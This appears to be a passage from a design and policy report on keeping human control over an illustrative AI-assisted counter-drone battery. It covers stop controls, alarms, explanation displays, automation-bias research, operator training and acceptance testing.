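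After the operator presses stop, the console should distinguish between "stop sent", "launcher holding" and "interceptor diverted". An operator who sees only "stop" may look away when a failed link has blocked the order. MIL-STD-1472 requires the system to show the outcome of an aborted process and any action the user must take next. However, its maximum response times for critical systems, including fire control, allow up to 2 seconds for an update from the host computer, which is 40% of the interceptor's 5-second flight. The specification needs a shorter limit for the stop control, perhaps half a second from the press to the launcher's acknowledgement.

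Some stops must be automatic. For example, a launcher must hold fire when it loses its link to the crew. The crew can also mistake a frozen radar picture for a quiet sky, so when the link fails, the console should grey out the picture and show its age in large figures.

An interceptor in flight also needs a default for when its link fails. It cannot then receive the further operator input that Directive 3000.09 allows, so it has to end the engagement. Designers should choose where it falls, because self-destruction over a barracks could also kill people. Boulanin and colleagues class such fail-safe mechanisms as limits on the weapon itself, separate from human supervision. This distinction is useful when writing specifications, because the mechanisms must still work when supervision has failed.

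### Alarms

Each warning proposed so far is reasonable, but together they could overload the crew. If the radar link fails with eight tracks on the screen, the console might produce eight "no data" alerts. At the illustrative 20 seconds each, dismissing them would take 160 seconds, longer than a drone's whole approach. The console should instead show one alert for the failed link and mark the eight tracks as out of date.

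Designers also have to decide how easily a warning triggers. Suppose 10 of 200 tracks have wrong labels. A sensitive conflict warning flags 9 of the 10, but also flags 57 correct labels. A stricter one flags 7 wrong labels and about 10 correct ones. If the sensitive version's false warnings teach the crew to dismiss half of its flags, the crew will catch only four or five wrong labels, compared with seven if it still takes the stricter version seriously.

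MIL-STD-1472 has detailed rules for drawing attention:

- Flashing is for mission-critical events, with no more than two rates, and the faster rate marks the more critical information.
- Text that people must read does not flash. A symbol beside it can.
- Sound supplements a visual signal and directs the user to the right display.
- When responsibility passes to another user, such as at a change of shift, the system provides the status of the alarms.

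Acknowledging an alarm should silence the sound but leave the light on until someone fixes the fault. Otherwise, the person who acknowledged the alarm may be the only one who knows about the fault.

Under one rule in the standard, error messages leave out errors in parts of the system that users don't normally see, unless the user asks for detailed diagnostics. This spares office workers confusing messages, but it could do harm if a supplier applied it literally to the battery. The crew doesn't normally see the identification receiver, and a fault in it changes what a silent track means. The specification should require the console to show every fault that affects how the crew should interpret a label.

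### How much to explain

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model in 2014 for deciding what software should reveal to the person supervising it. Their situation-awareness-based agent transparency model has three levels, one for each part of situation awareness. For the light aircraft, they might look like this:

- *Level 1, what the software is doing:* "Track 14 labelled hostile drone. Waiting for approval."
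- *Level 2, why:* "Speed matches a drone. Altitude does not."
- *Level 3, what it expects and how certain it is:* "Reaches the 1 km line in 70 seconds. About 1 in 3 tracks like this were hostile."

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle through simulated missions, while software recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. Each participant worked with level 1 alone, with levels 1 and 2, and with all three levels. In each condition, the recommended plan was wrong in three of eight missions because the software lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent.

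As transparency increased, people made better decisions about which plan to use and trusted the software more. Their response times and workload did not increase, which was encouraging because earlier research had found that transparency raised both.

Participants in this experiment saw wrong advice in three missions out of eight, which gave them good reason to keep checking, whereas a battery's crew might see a wrong label once a month. The participants were also choosing plans for vehicles, while the crew has 90 seconds to decide whether to destroy something.

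In a later systematic review of 17 experiments, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir found that transparency generally helped. They found promising effects on situation awareness and performance, without added workload, when people were responding to a system's proposals or supervising it. The results varied with the task, the type of software and how well designers had built the extra information into the main display. The buyer therefore cannot assume that a particular explanation will help the battery's crew or leave their response time unchanged.

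In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) considers explanation displays important for dealing with misplaced trust and opaque AI. But she warns that they also make the interaction more complex, which can compromise human control.

The battery's time margin shows how this could happen. At four words a second, a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds to read. Adding that to the median response time would raise the share of late responses from 11% to about 31%. A line that takes 2 seconds to read would raise the share only to about 13%, and might save time overall if the operator no longer had to search for the altitude.

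The console should therefore always show level 1 and the countdown from level 3, and reduce level 2 to the one or two facts that best support or contradict the label. Longer explanations can wait until after the engagement, when the crew and engineers have time to work out why the classifier misclassified a light aircraft as a drone.

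## Checking that operators correct a wrong recommendation

An operator may approve a shot at a light aircraft mislabelled "hostile drone" even when the display shows the aircraft's altitude right beside the label. The buyer therefore needs to check whether crews correct the classifier when it is wrong and accept its labels when it is right.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice, such as a proposal to fire at the light aircraft, and errors of omission, in which the operator misses something because the system did not flag it, such as a hostile drone that the classifier labelled as a bird. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, leads operators to reject correct advice. For example, a crew might hold fire on a real drone because the classifier mistook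 a bird for one an hour earlier.

### Scoring reliance from four counts

Suppose the battery tracks 1,000 objects over several months of attacks, of which 950 are hostile drones and 50 are friendly. The classifier labels all 950 drones correctly but also labels 5 of the friendly objects as hostile. The crew sees 955 hostile labels, 950 correct and 5 wrong, and can accept or reject each one. The table compares three crews. The two that check labels also reject 2% of the correct ones.

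| Crew | Wrong labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels accepted | Correct labels rejected | Right decisions on all 1,000 tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every hostile label | 5 | 0 | 950 | 0 | 99.50% |
| Catches 60% of wrong labels | 2 | 3 | 931 | 19 | 97.90% |
| Catches 90% of wrong labels | 0.5 | 4.5 | 931 | 19 | 98.05% |

The figures in the last column hold only if no crew fires at any of the other 45 friendly objects. Figures that include half a track are averages, so the best crew would fire at one friendly object in every 2,000 tracks.

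The crew that checks nothing has the highest overall accuracy, but it fires at five friendly objects. Wrong labels are so rare that accepting them all has little effect on overall accuracy, which also gives a missed drone and a shot at a friendly aircraft equal weight. Evaluators should instead report the share of wrong labels the crew accepted and the share of correct labels it rejected, with the counts behind each. If there are only five wrong labels, each one accepted adds 20 percentage points to the first share.

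Cases where the crew runs out of time should also be recorded separately. Under control by consent, the launcher holds fire if nobody responds, so a slow crew could appear to have rejected a wrong label that it never examined. The four counts also leave out errors of omission, because in those cases the system gives no advice to accept or reject. The test suggested earlier for quiet watches, which uses a hostile drone mislabelled as a bird, can measure these errors.

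### Why stated trust is a poor measure

Asking operators how much they trust the classifier would be cheaper, but a high rating could come from a crew that knows when the classifier is reliable or from one that has stopped checking.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an experiment on AI advice about healthy meals, found that people who reported more trust followed more of the wrong advice about which ingredient to remove, but not significantly more of the correct advice. Trust ratings can also change when behaviour does not. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, trust fell with fatigue or continued use, but fatigue did not change how people used the aid.

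Sceptical comments about AI don't show that an operator will correct a wrong recommendation. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Someone who believes this might still follow the computer's advice when unsure and short of time.

### Two experiments with civilians

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most rounds, a teammate then gave an opinion and participants could change their answer. Horowitz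 and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing, and whether it was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern by arguing that people with a little knowledge are overconfident about what the technology can do. Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right.

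Changing an answer to match the aid is not necessarily a mistake. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so following a well-tested aid would often have been sensible. The battery's operator has less reason to defer to the aid, because the screen shows the altitude and camera image.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily an unreliable robot could change people's minds. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants answered from memory which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a simulated missile.

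| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision on whether to fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot chose its disagreements at random, and the laboratory participants were right 72.1% of the time, so the robot was wrong in about 72% of the disagreements. Participants deferred to it in most cases, even though it had told them it could be wrong. Those who deferred had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who did not.

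The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, participants changed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed with them, and 65.1% when a plain machine with a text box did. A supplier therefore cannot assume that a plain label on a console will have little influence.

Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real military targeting. Participants relied only on memory and never learned whether their earlier answers were right. For the battery's crew, the closest equivalent would be an unclear track in fog, so evaluators should include some of these tracks in their trials.

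### Cadets, serving personnel and radiologists

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. The cadets rejected correct advice almost as often as the civilians did (44.4% and 45.1%).

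These percentages are easy to misread because Kahn and colleagues divided by all the trials with AI advice in the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was correct. Using a statistical model, they estimate that a cadet had an 8.3% chance of following wrong advice and a civilian had an 18.2% chance.

The reported rejection rates are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and the number of trials suggests that they included cases in which the advice matched the person's first answer. If so, someone who kept a correct first answer after the AI agreed with it would count as having rejected correct advice. In a trial of the battery, evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing the advice with the crew's final decision.

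The cadets seem to have resisted wrong advice better than the civilians. A trust questionnaire would not have shown this difference, because average trust in AI was almost the same in both groups (0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians, on a scale from 0 to 1). It is less clear that military education was responsible. The cadets were better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the civilians, although the statistical model accounted for this. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause.

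*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting aid. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and explanations reduced this aversion. The aversion is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the software recommends. But people can distrust advice in general and still fail to recognise when a particular recommendation is wrong. They may also take more care in an experiment than during months of reviewing targets for only seconds each.

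In an Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked participants whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. The labels had no significant effect in simple scenes where people felt confident in what they saw. This fits Holbrook and colleagues' finding that people who were unsure were the most likely to give way to the AI. A trial with only clear targets could therefore make a crew look more independent of the AI than it is.

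Experienced professionals also follow wrong recommendations, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

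People tend to defer when they are unsure, and that is a better lesson to take from these experiments than their percentages, which should not go into a battery's specification. One reason is that the advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft and robot tasks, and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms, whereas only about 0.5% of the battery's hostile labels are wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when an aid was consistently accurate. A battery crew might therefore do worse than the civilians did, particularly if its training encourages trust in the software, as the Patriot crews' training did.

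### Advice from language models

A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, could give the commander a paragraph of advice instead of a label. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes possible military roles ranging from chatbots that advise people to agents that act on their own. Fluent advice may sound more certain than the evidence justifies. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but reports that none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

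Some evidence comes from outside the armed forces. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias with a language model even when it was wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), an experiment with 1,242 people, models and paid human persuaders tried to steer quiz takers towards right or wrong answers, and the models were more persuasive. A battery commander has much more at stake than a quiz taker, but may have less time to question the answer.

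This kind of advice is harder to score. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* points out that military planning rarely has a single correct answer, and the four counts require one. Evaluators can partly get around this by splitting the advice into claims they can check, such as "no crewed aircraft is due within 15 km". They can make one claim false and see whether the commander catches it, or remove an important fact and see whether the commander asks for it. They would still need experienced officers to judge whether the whole plan was sensible.

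### Four remedies and their cost

Designers can ask operators for their own judgement before showing the system's advice, display contrary evidence beside it, require a reason for accepting it, or add an independent second reviewer. The extra seconds below are illustrative and come on top of the crew's median response time of 63 seconds. With that median, 11% of responses are late.

| Remedy | Evidence in these studies | Extra time | Late responses |
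|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | Part of a group of designs that reduced overreliance | 5 s | 16% |
| Contrary evidence beside the advice | Indirect | 2 s | 13% |
| Required reason | Not tested | 10 s | 23% |
| Second reviewer working in parallel | Not tested | 0–5 s | 11–16% |

The evidence for *own judgement first* comes mainly from Buçinca and colleagues, who showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which made them answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it.

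When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the plain designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the plain designs and 27% with the forcing designs, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. The forcing designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than waiting. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so the display that crews like best may not be the safest.

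The 30-second wait would be hard to justify in the battery, because more than half of the crew's responses would be late if they spent it doing nothing. Having operators answer before they see the recommendation would cause less delay, but participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study did this and usually deferred to the recommendation anyway. The battery's alert also sounds only for hostile labels, so it reveals the classifier's label before the operator answers. To get an independent judgement, the console would have to alert the operator to some birds and friendly drones as well, without showing any labels. That would add work, so answering first is better suited to a targeting aid whose analysts have half an hour for each file.

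Unlike an ordinary explanation, which usually gives reasons for accepting the advice, *contrary evidence* gives reasons to doubt it. Buçinca and colleagues note that people may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that favours designs that encourage people to verify the output independently, and that warns that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Marking the light aircraft's unusual altitude gives the operator something to verify, but such a marker would not help if a friendly drone flew at the same height and speed as a hostile one.

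A *required reason* at least leaves a record for investigators. Operators would fill it in out of habit if it appeared before every shot, as with the "Are you sure?" box, so the console should require a reason only when an operator accepts a label despite a marked conflict. It should offer a short list of reasons, because typing takes too long.

A *second reviewer* can help a great deal, but only if they work independently, as the commander and the fire-control operator do in their separate checks. Two independent reviewers who each catch 60% of wrong labels would together miss an average of 5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the five, compared with 2 for one reviewer. People defer to other people as well as to machines. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, participants changed their answers about 24% of the time after advice from a well-tested human analyst. The console should therefore hide each reviewer's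 answer until both have finished. If the crews have nobody free to be the second reviewer, three crews would need three more people.

For the battery, contrary evidence is the best measure to try first because it takes the least time. A second reviewer is worth adding where light aircraft are common and the base can staff the post.

### Does a human approver guarantee control?

Requiring a person's approval before the battery can fire guarantees that someone has a chance to stop the shot, and it makes clear who authorised it. It does not guarantee that anyone will notice a mistake. A supplier may cite the requirement as proof that a person controls the battery, but the crew that approved every hostile label met it and still let all five wrong ones through.

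The argument is weaker still for targeting aids. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that only recommends targets, and blame the lack of scrutiny on a "flawed presumption" about the human role. Talbert (2026) adds in *The Triage Trap* that such software can determine which options reach the commander. A commander who rejects the building that the software highlights still cannot choose one that it never showed.

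A better argument for keeping a person in the decision is that people and software make different mistakes. Suppose the tracking operator, working without the classifier's label, misidentifies 5 of the 50 friendly tracks. If these errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the operator will catch 90% of the classifier's five mistakes on average. But if both struggle with small aircraft at dusk, an equally accurate operator might misidentify two of those five tracks and catch only 60% of the mistakes.

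Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, explored this idea by simulating a vehicle crossing a network of mined roads. The AI was fast, but its performance varied greatly with the terrain, while the human was slower and steadier. They compared several ways of combining the two, including human approval and giving each the terrain it handled best. The combined results did not simply fall between those of the human alone and the AI alone, and some arrangements compared very differently on a larger map. The "human" was a set of rules in a computer model, so these results are a reason to test several arrangements with real crews.

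The differences between people and software may also shrink with use. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) cites an Air Force Research Laboratory paper warning that language models can make their users think more alike. If officers start to reason like the model, they will be less likely to notice its mistakes.

Evaluators can measure how much the operators' errors overlap with the classifier's before the battery enters service. They would ask operators to identify recorded tracks from the camera image, altitude and speed, without the classifier's label. If both get the same tracks wrong, another approver looking at the same screen will add little, and the battery needs a different source of evidence, such as flight plans. If operators correctly identify the tracks the classifier gets wrong, but accept the wrong label when they see it, the problem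 is overreliance, and the designers should change how and when the console shows the label.

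## Training and qualifying operators and commanders

Marking an unusual altitude on the screen helps only if the operator knows what that altitude could mean. The illustrative battery's crew has to learn what normal traffic near the base looks like and where the classifier makes mistakes, and to practice using this knowledge within 90 seconds.

### What each role needs to know

| Role | What the system can do | Where it fails | How failure shows | When to stop it |
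|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Label tracks out to 6 km | Fog, crossing tracks, unfamiliar aircraft | Altitude or camera image contradicts the label | The evidence contradicts the label, or the picture is out of date |
| Commander | Fire with or without approval, depending on the mode | Traffic unlike the trials, or more tracks than the crew can check | Operators keep correcting labels, or tracks wait too long | The conditions for control by veto no longer hold |
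| Maintainers | Give known readings when the sensors and links are healthy | Misaligned camera, missing identification codes, wrong software version | Radar and camera disagree, or the same fault keeps returning | A fault changes what a label or a silent track means |

Commanders' training is easy to neglect because commanders seldom touch the console. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes an officer in 2003 who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode, so a launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know what the order would do in that mode or forgot under pressure.

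### The duties in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense requires the military services to certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. The training must prepare them to exercise appropriate judgement and follow the law of war. The services must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes.

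Before a weapon that needs senior review is fielded, three officials must also verify that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it. The battery would probably be exempt from this check, but the services' own duties would still apply.

The directive sets no minimum hours, pass mark or expiry date for the certificate. A service could arguably comply by recording that operators attended a course. The certificate covers only operators, although commanders must also understand the system. The directive assigns no specific duty to train maintainers.

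The British rule covers more people. According to *Principles into Practice*, JSP 936 requires defence personnel involved with AI systems to be suitably qualified and experienced, so that they understand how a system behaves and where its limits are. This seems to include maintainers, and a classroom course alone cannot provide the required experience. But "suitably" is as vague as the American "adequate", so whoever writes the specification in either country still has to define the standard.

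### Why drills did not prepare Patriot crews

After the 2003 shoot-downs, an Army board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over high-level judgement. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, trace the problem to the Army's habit of teaching air battles much as it taught soldiers to set up the equipment. Setup follows a fixed order, and an instructor can check each step. In an air battle, the next step depends on the evidence, and several sequences may lead to a good result, so a trainee can pass every step separately without understanding the battle.

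A drill for the illustrative battery might be to select the track, read the label, arm the launcher and fire. A crew could perform every step correctly and still fire on a light aircraft mislabelled as hostile. If the label is right in every practice run, the crew also learns to fire whenever it reads "hostile".

Automation also makes it harder to learn on the job. With manual equipment, people start with easy cases and work up to difficult ones. An automated system handles the easy cases itself and may filter out information that novices would use to learn what normal traffic looks like. Hawley and colleagues leave open whether operators should first train with less automation.

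### What Hawley proposed

Hawley and colleagues recommended *deliberate practice*, in which trainees work repeatedly on particular skills while an expert watches and explains their mistakes. They contrasted this with much of the training in Patriot units, where crews played through scenarios without close supervision. They also wanted training to include unexpected events in the scenarios and to set pass standards for the whole job instead of separate tasks. Scenarios need replacing regularly, because trainees who have used one about three times recognise it and start to game it.

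All this takes time. Hawley and colleagues compared how long it took to qualify for three similar jobs:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer in charge of a battery's engagements | About 8 months |
| Israeli officer in the equivalent post | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

These periods include time spent working in a unit or control centre, not just instruction. The comparison does not show that Israeli crews make fewer mistakes, and Hawley and colleagues do not claim that either of the longer programmes is the right length. They cite an estimate that any complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice to reach the lowest level of expertise, but the battery has one kind of target and a simpler job than Patriot. Its buyer should make the course as long as trainees need to meet the pass standard.

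Hawley's team later built a demonstration course with the Army's air defence school, using soldiers from an operational unit as trainees and expert soldiers as instructors. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reports positive results but no scores. Patriot units could then acquire the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

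### A qualification sequence for the battery

Hawley and colleagues recommend training individuals before crews. For the battery, the sequence could have four stages:

1. *System knowledge.* Trainees identify recorded tracks without labels, then compare their answers with the classifier's. They also explain what the launcher will do in each mode if nobody acts.
2. *Seeded errors.* Instructors insert wrong labels into simulator runs without warning. Some make a light aircraft look hostile, and others make a drone look like a bird.
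3. *Degraded equipment.* Instructors freeze the radar picture, disable the identification receiver or cut the link to the launcher. They start with one fault at a time and later combine them.
4. *Whole-crew exercise.* The commander who will authorise real shots takes part, with radio calls to answer and a change of watch in the middle. Some runs take place between 02:00 and 06:00.

In one run of the last stage, instructors should secretly ask the commander to approve a shot at a light aircraft. This tests whether a junior operator will press stop after a senior officer has said to fire. If a member of a qualified crew leaves, the new crew should repeat the last stage, because its members have not yet practised relying on each other.

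A pass mark based only on speed would favour a crew that approves every label, since that is the fastest way to work. A better one might read:

> *In 60 simulated tracks, the crew shall correct or stop at least 17 of 20 wrong labels and engage at least 35 of 40 correctly labelled drones, each before its deadline. Silence shall not count as a correction.*

The figures are illustrative. Suppose a crew catches or misses each wrong label independently of the others. A crew that catches 90% of wrong labels would meet the first condition about 87% of the time, and a crew that catches 60% would meet it less than 2% of the time. A shorter test, with 10 wrong labels and a pass mark of 9, would be less reliable because the better crew would pass only 74% of the time and the weaker one about 5%.

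The crew will be unusually suspicious during this test because a third of the labels are wrong, so instructors should add a long, quiet run with one wrong label near the end. A single miss should not fail a crew, but the instructor can review it with the operators while they still remember what they were looking at.

### Rare failures and fading skills

In the earlier example, the battery's classifier wrongly labelled five friendly objects as hostile over several months. That averages fewer than two for each of the three crews, so a new operator might finish a deployment without seeing such an error.

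Research cited by Hawley and colleagues suggests that this would make the crew less watchful. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found that more reliable automation does more harm when it fails, and that people check the underlying information less carefully when the system recommends a choice. Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder found that people can manage imperfect automation if they know beforehand what kinds of error to expect and why. Instructors should therefore explain specific errors to the battery's crew, for example that the classifier often mistakes light aircraft for drones when fog hides their wings, rather than just saying that "no system is perfect".

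Practising failures may help, but experience with Patriot suggests that crews do not always apply what they have learned to new failures. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shoot-downs to its training and taught crews to question the system's identifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. The Army did not compare these crews with others who had missed the new training, so the mistakes could have been more common without it. Hawley and colleagues had warned earlier that an abnormal event can become routine if trainees see it often enough. Instructors should therefore keep changing the object, the fault and the clue that reveals the fault.

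Skills also fade without use, which psychologists call *skill decay*. The battery's operators will rarely identify a track without the classifier's help, so their ability to do so unaided may decline even if they work at the console every day. Hawley points to the same problem among pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls. Simulator sessions can slow the decline but cannot reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen.

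The buyer can find out how often crews need refreshers by retesting them with new scenarios one, three and six months after they qualify. If most crews pass at three months and fail at six, a refresher every three months would be a reasonable start. Israeli Patriot crews take periodic practical exams, and anyone who fails comes off alert duty automatically. The battery could adopt the same rule if it had enough people to replace those who fail.

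### When an update should trigger retraining

The directive requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. The services must retest the weapon after changes, but the directive does not explicitly require them to retrain its crew. The battery could therefore receive a new classifier overnight while its operators still expect the old one's mistakes.

Puscas points out that a system that keeps learning may develop differently in service from the version on which operators trained. Operators also tend to carry old habits over to a new interface. A retraining rule for the battery could depend on what has changed:

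| Change | What the crew does before using it |
|---|---|
| Fix that leaves labels, controls and timing alone | Reads a notice |
| New screen layout or control | Repeats simulator runs until it meets the deadlines again |
| Retrained classifier that labels some tracks differently | Reviews the changed labels and practises with the new errors |
| New mode, or a change in what happens if nobody acts | Repeats the full qualification with the commander |
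| New type of drone or local air traffic, with no update | Practises identifying the new objects |

A classifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether crews need retraining after an update. Suppose the old version mislabels 10 of 1,000 recorded tracks and the new one mislabels 8. If only 2 of those 8 errors are the same as before, 6 are new, and the crew may look for mistakes in the wrong places. The supplier should run both versions on the same tracks and give the instructors a list of every label that changed.

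The last row of the table matters because old knowledge can mislead operators when their surroundings change. US air traffic controllers who move to another centre restart their on-the-job training, although experienced ones may finish it faster.

If the supplier releases updates every month, retraining could take much of the crew's time, so it makes sense to group minor changes. An urgent safety fix should go in immediately, but the launcher should stay under control by consent until the crew has practised with the fix.

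### Training in 2025 and 2026

Crews in constant demand struggle to find time for training. General James Mingus, then the US Army's vice chief of staff, called Patriot "our most stressed force element", as reported in TWZ's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*. Only 14 of the Army's 15 Patriot battalions were available, apart from two that do training, and one had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days. A long deployment gives a crew experience but may leave little time for instruction. Expanding the force should eventually ease the pressure, but the Army will first need experienced people to teach the new crews.

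Deloitte's *Defence AI* describes mobile teams that travel to Ukrainian units to keep soldiers' skills current on Delta, a system that combines battlefield reports from drones, satellites and other sources. A similar team could visit the battery with each major update, so the crew could train without leaving the base undefended.

Commanders also have more general teaching material, such as the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) AI handbook for NATO leaders, which explains that AI can fail unpredictably in conditions outside its training data. The battery's commander still needs to know which conditions at this base fall outside that data. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that the staffing shortage GAO found in the Pentagon's responsible-AI office could make it harder to build such knowledge across the force.

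### Can a better interface replace training?

A supplier may offer a clearer display as a way to shorten the course. British defence guidance gives this idea some support because, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, it lists a lower need for training among the effects developers should consider when they design around users. A display that shows in plain words what the launcher will do next should take less time to learn than a set of mode codes. Instructors can then use the time saved to teach difficult identifications.

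But a safer control can also give operators more to learn. After the 2003 shoot-downs, the Army gave Patriot a feature called Weapon Safe, which required operators to approve each engagement explicitly. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley writes that design changes like this altered how crews used the system and, to his team's mild surprise, created new training needs. Puscas concludes that interface design cannot make up for a lack of effective training. Even if the battery's screen shows that an aircraft is at 400 metres, an operator still needs practice at stopping a shot that the commander wants to take.

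Suppliers can also make the opposite mistake and use training to cover for a poor design. The draft arrangement leaves the battery's crew 18 seconds short of the time they need to veto a shot, and practice might save them a few seconds but probably not all 18. Puscas notes that errors increase over a long watch even among people selected and trained for such work. Hawley, who has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon.

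Qualification results can help show whether a problem lies with a crew or with the design. If one crew in ten misses a low-flying light aircraft, that crew probably needs more practice. If eight in ten miss it after good instruction, the designers should change the display or the time allowed before instructors lengthen the course.

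## Testing crew and system together and deciding whether to accept them

Qualification tests show whether a particular crew is ready to use the illustrative counter-drone battery. The buyer must also decide whether the battery is good enough for crews in general. The classifier's accuracy on recorded tracks, which a supplier may offer as evidence, is a poor guide to how often a crew will fire at the wrong object.

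Suppose version A of the classifier labels 10 of 1,000 friendly tracks as hostile. Most are light aircraft flying high, and crews catch 9 of the 10 errors. Version B mislabels 5 of the 1,000, but these are aircraft flying low in haze, and crews catch 2. Version B makes fewer errors but leads to three unintended engagements, compared with one for version A.

For operational tests, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm, and how well they can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that advises the commander. It also describes workload as how much work the system can handle, so testers could comply by measuring how many tracks the classifier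 can process. The contract should therefore explicitly require testers to measure the crew's workload.

### From a drawing to a battery in service

Testers cannot try every situation a learned classifier might meet. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the reasons, including unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input and frequent changes of configuration. These make it risky to generalise from any one test, so the guidebook recommends involving testers throughout development, from the very start. It lists human-machine teaming and calibrated trust among the areas to test early, because problems there are expensive to fix later.

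The guidebook also covers the test frameworks of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's work on AI. One of them, from 2024, deals with human-systems integration, meaning how well equipment and the people who use it work together. For the battery, a sequence in this spirit might have six stages:

| Stage | What evaluators do | A problem they could find |
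|---|---|---|
| Concept | Walk operators through the steps on paper and estimate the times | The crew needs 33 seconds to veto a shot and has 15 |
| Prototype | Ask operators to find information on mock-up screens | Operators overlook the altitude |
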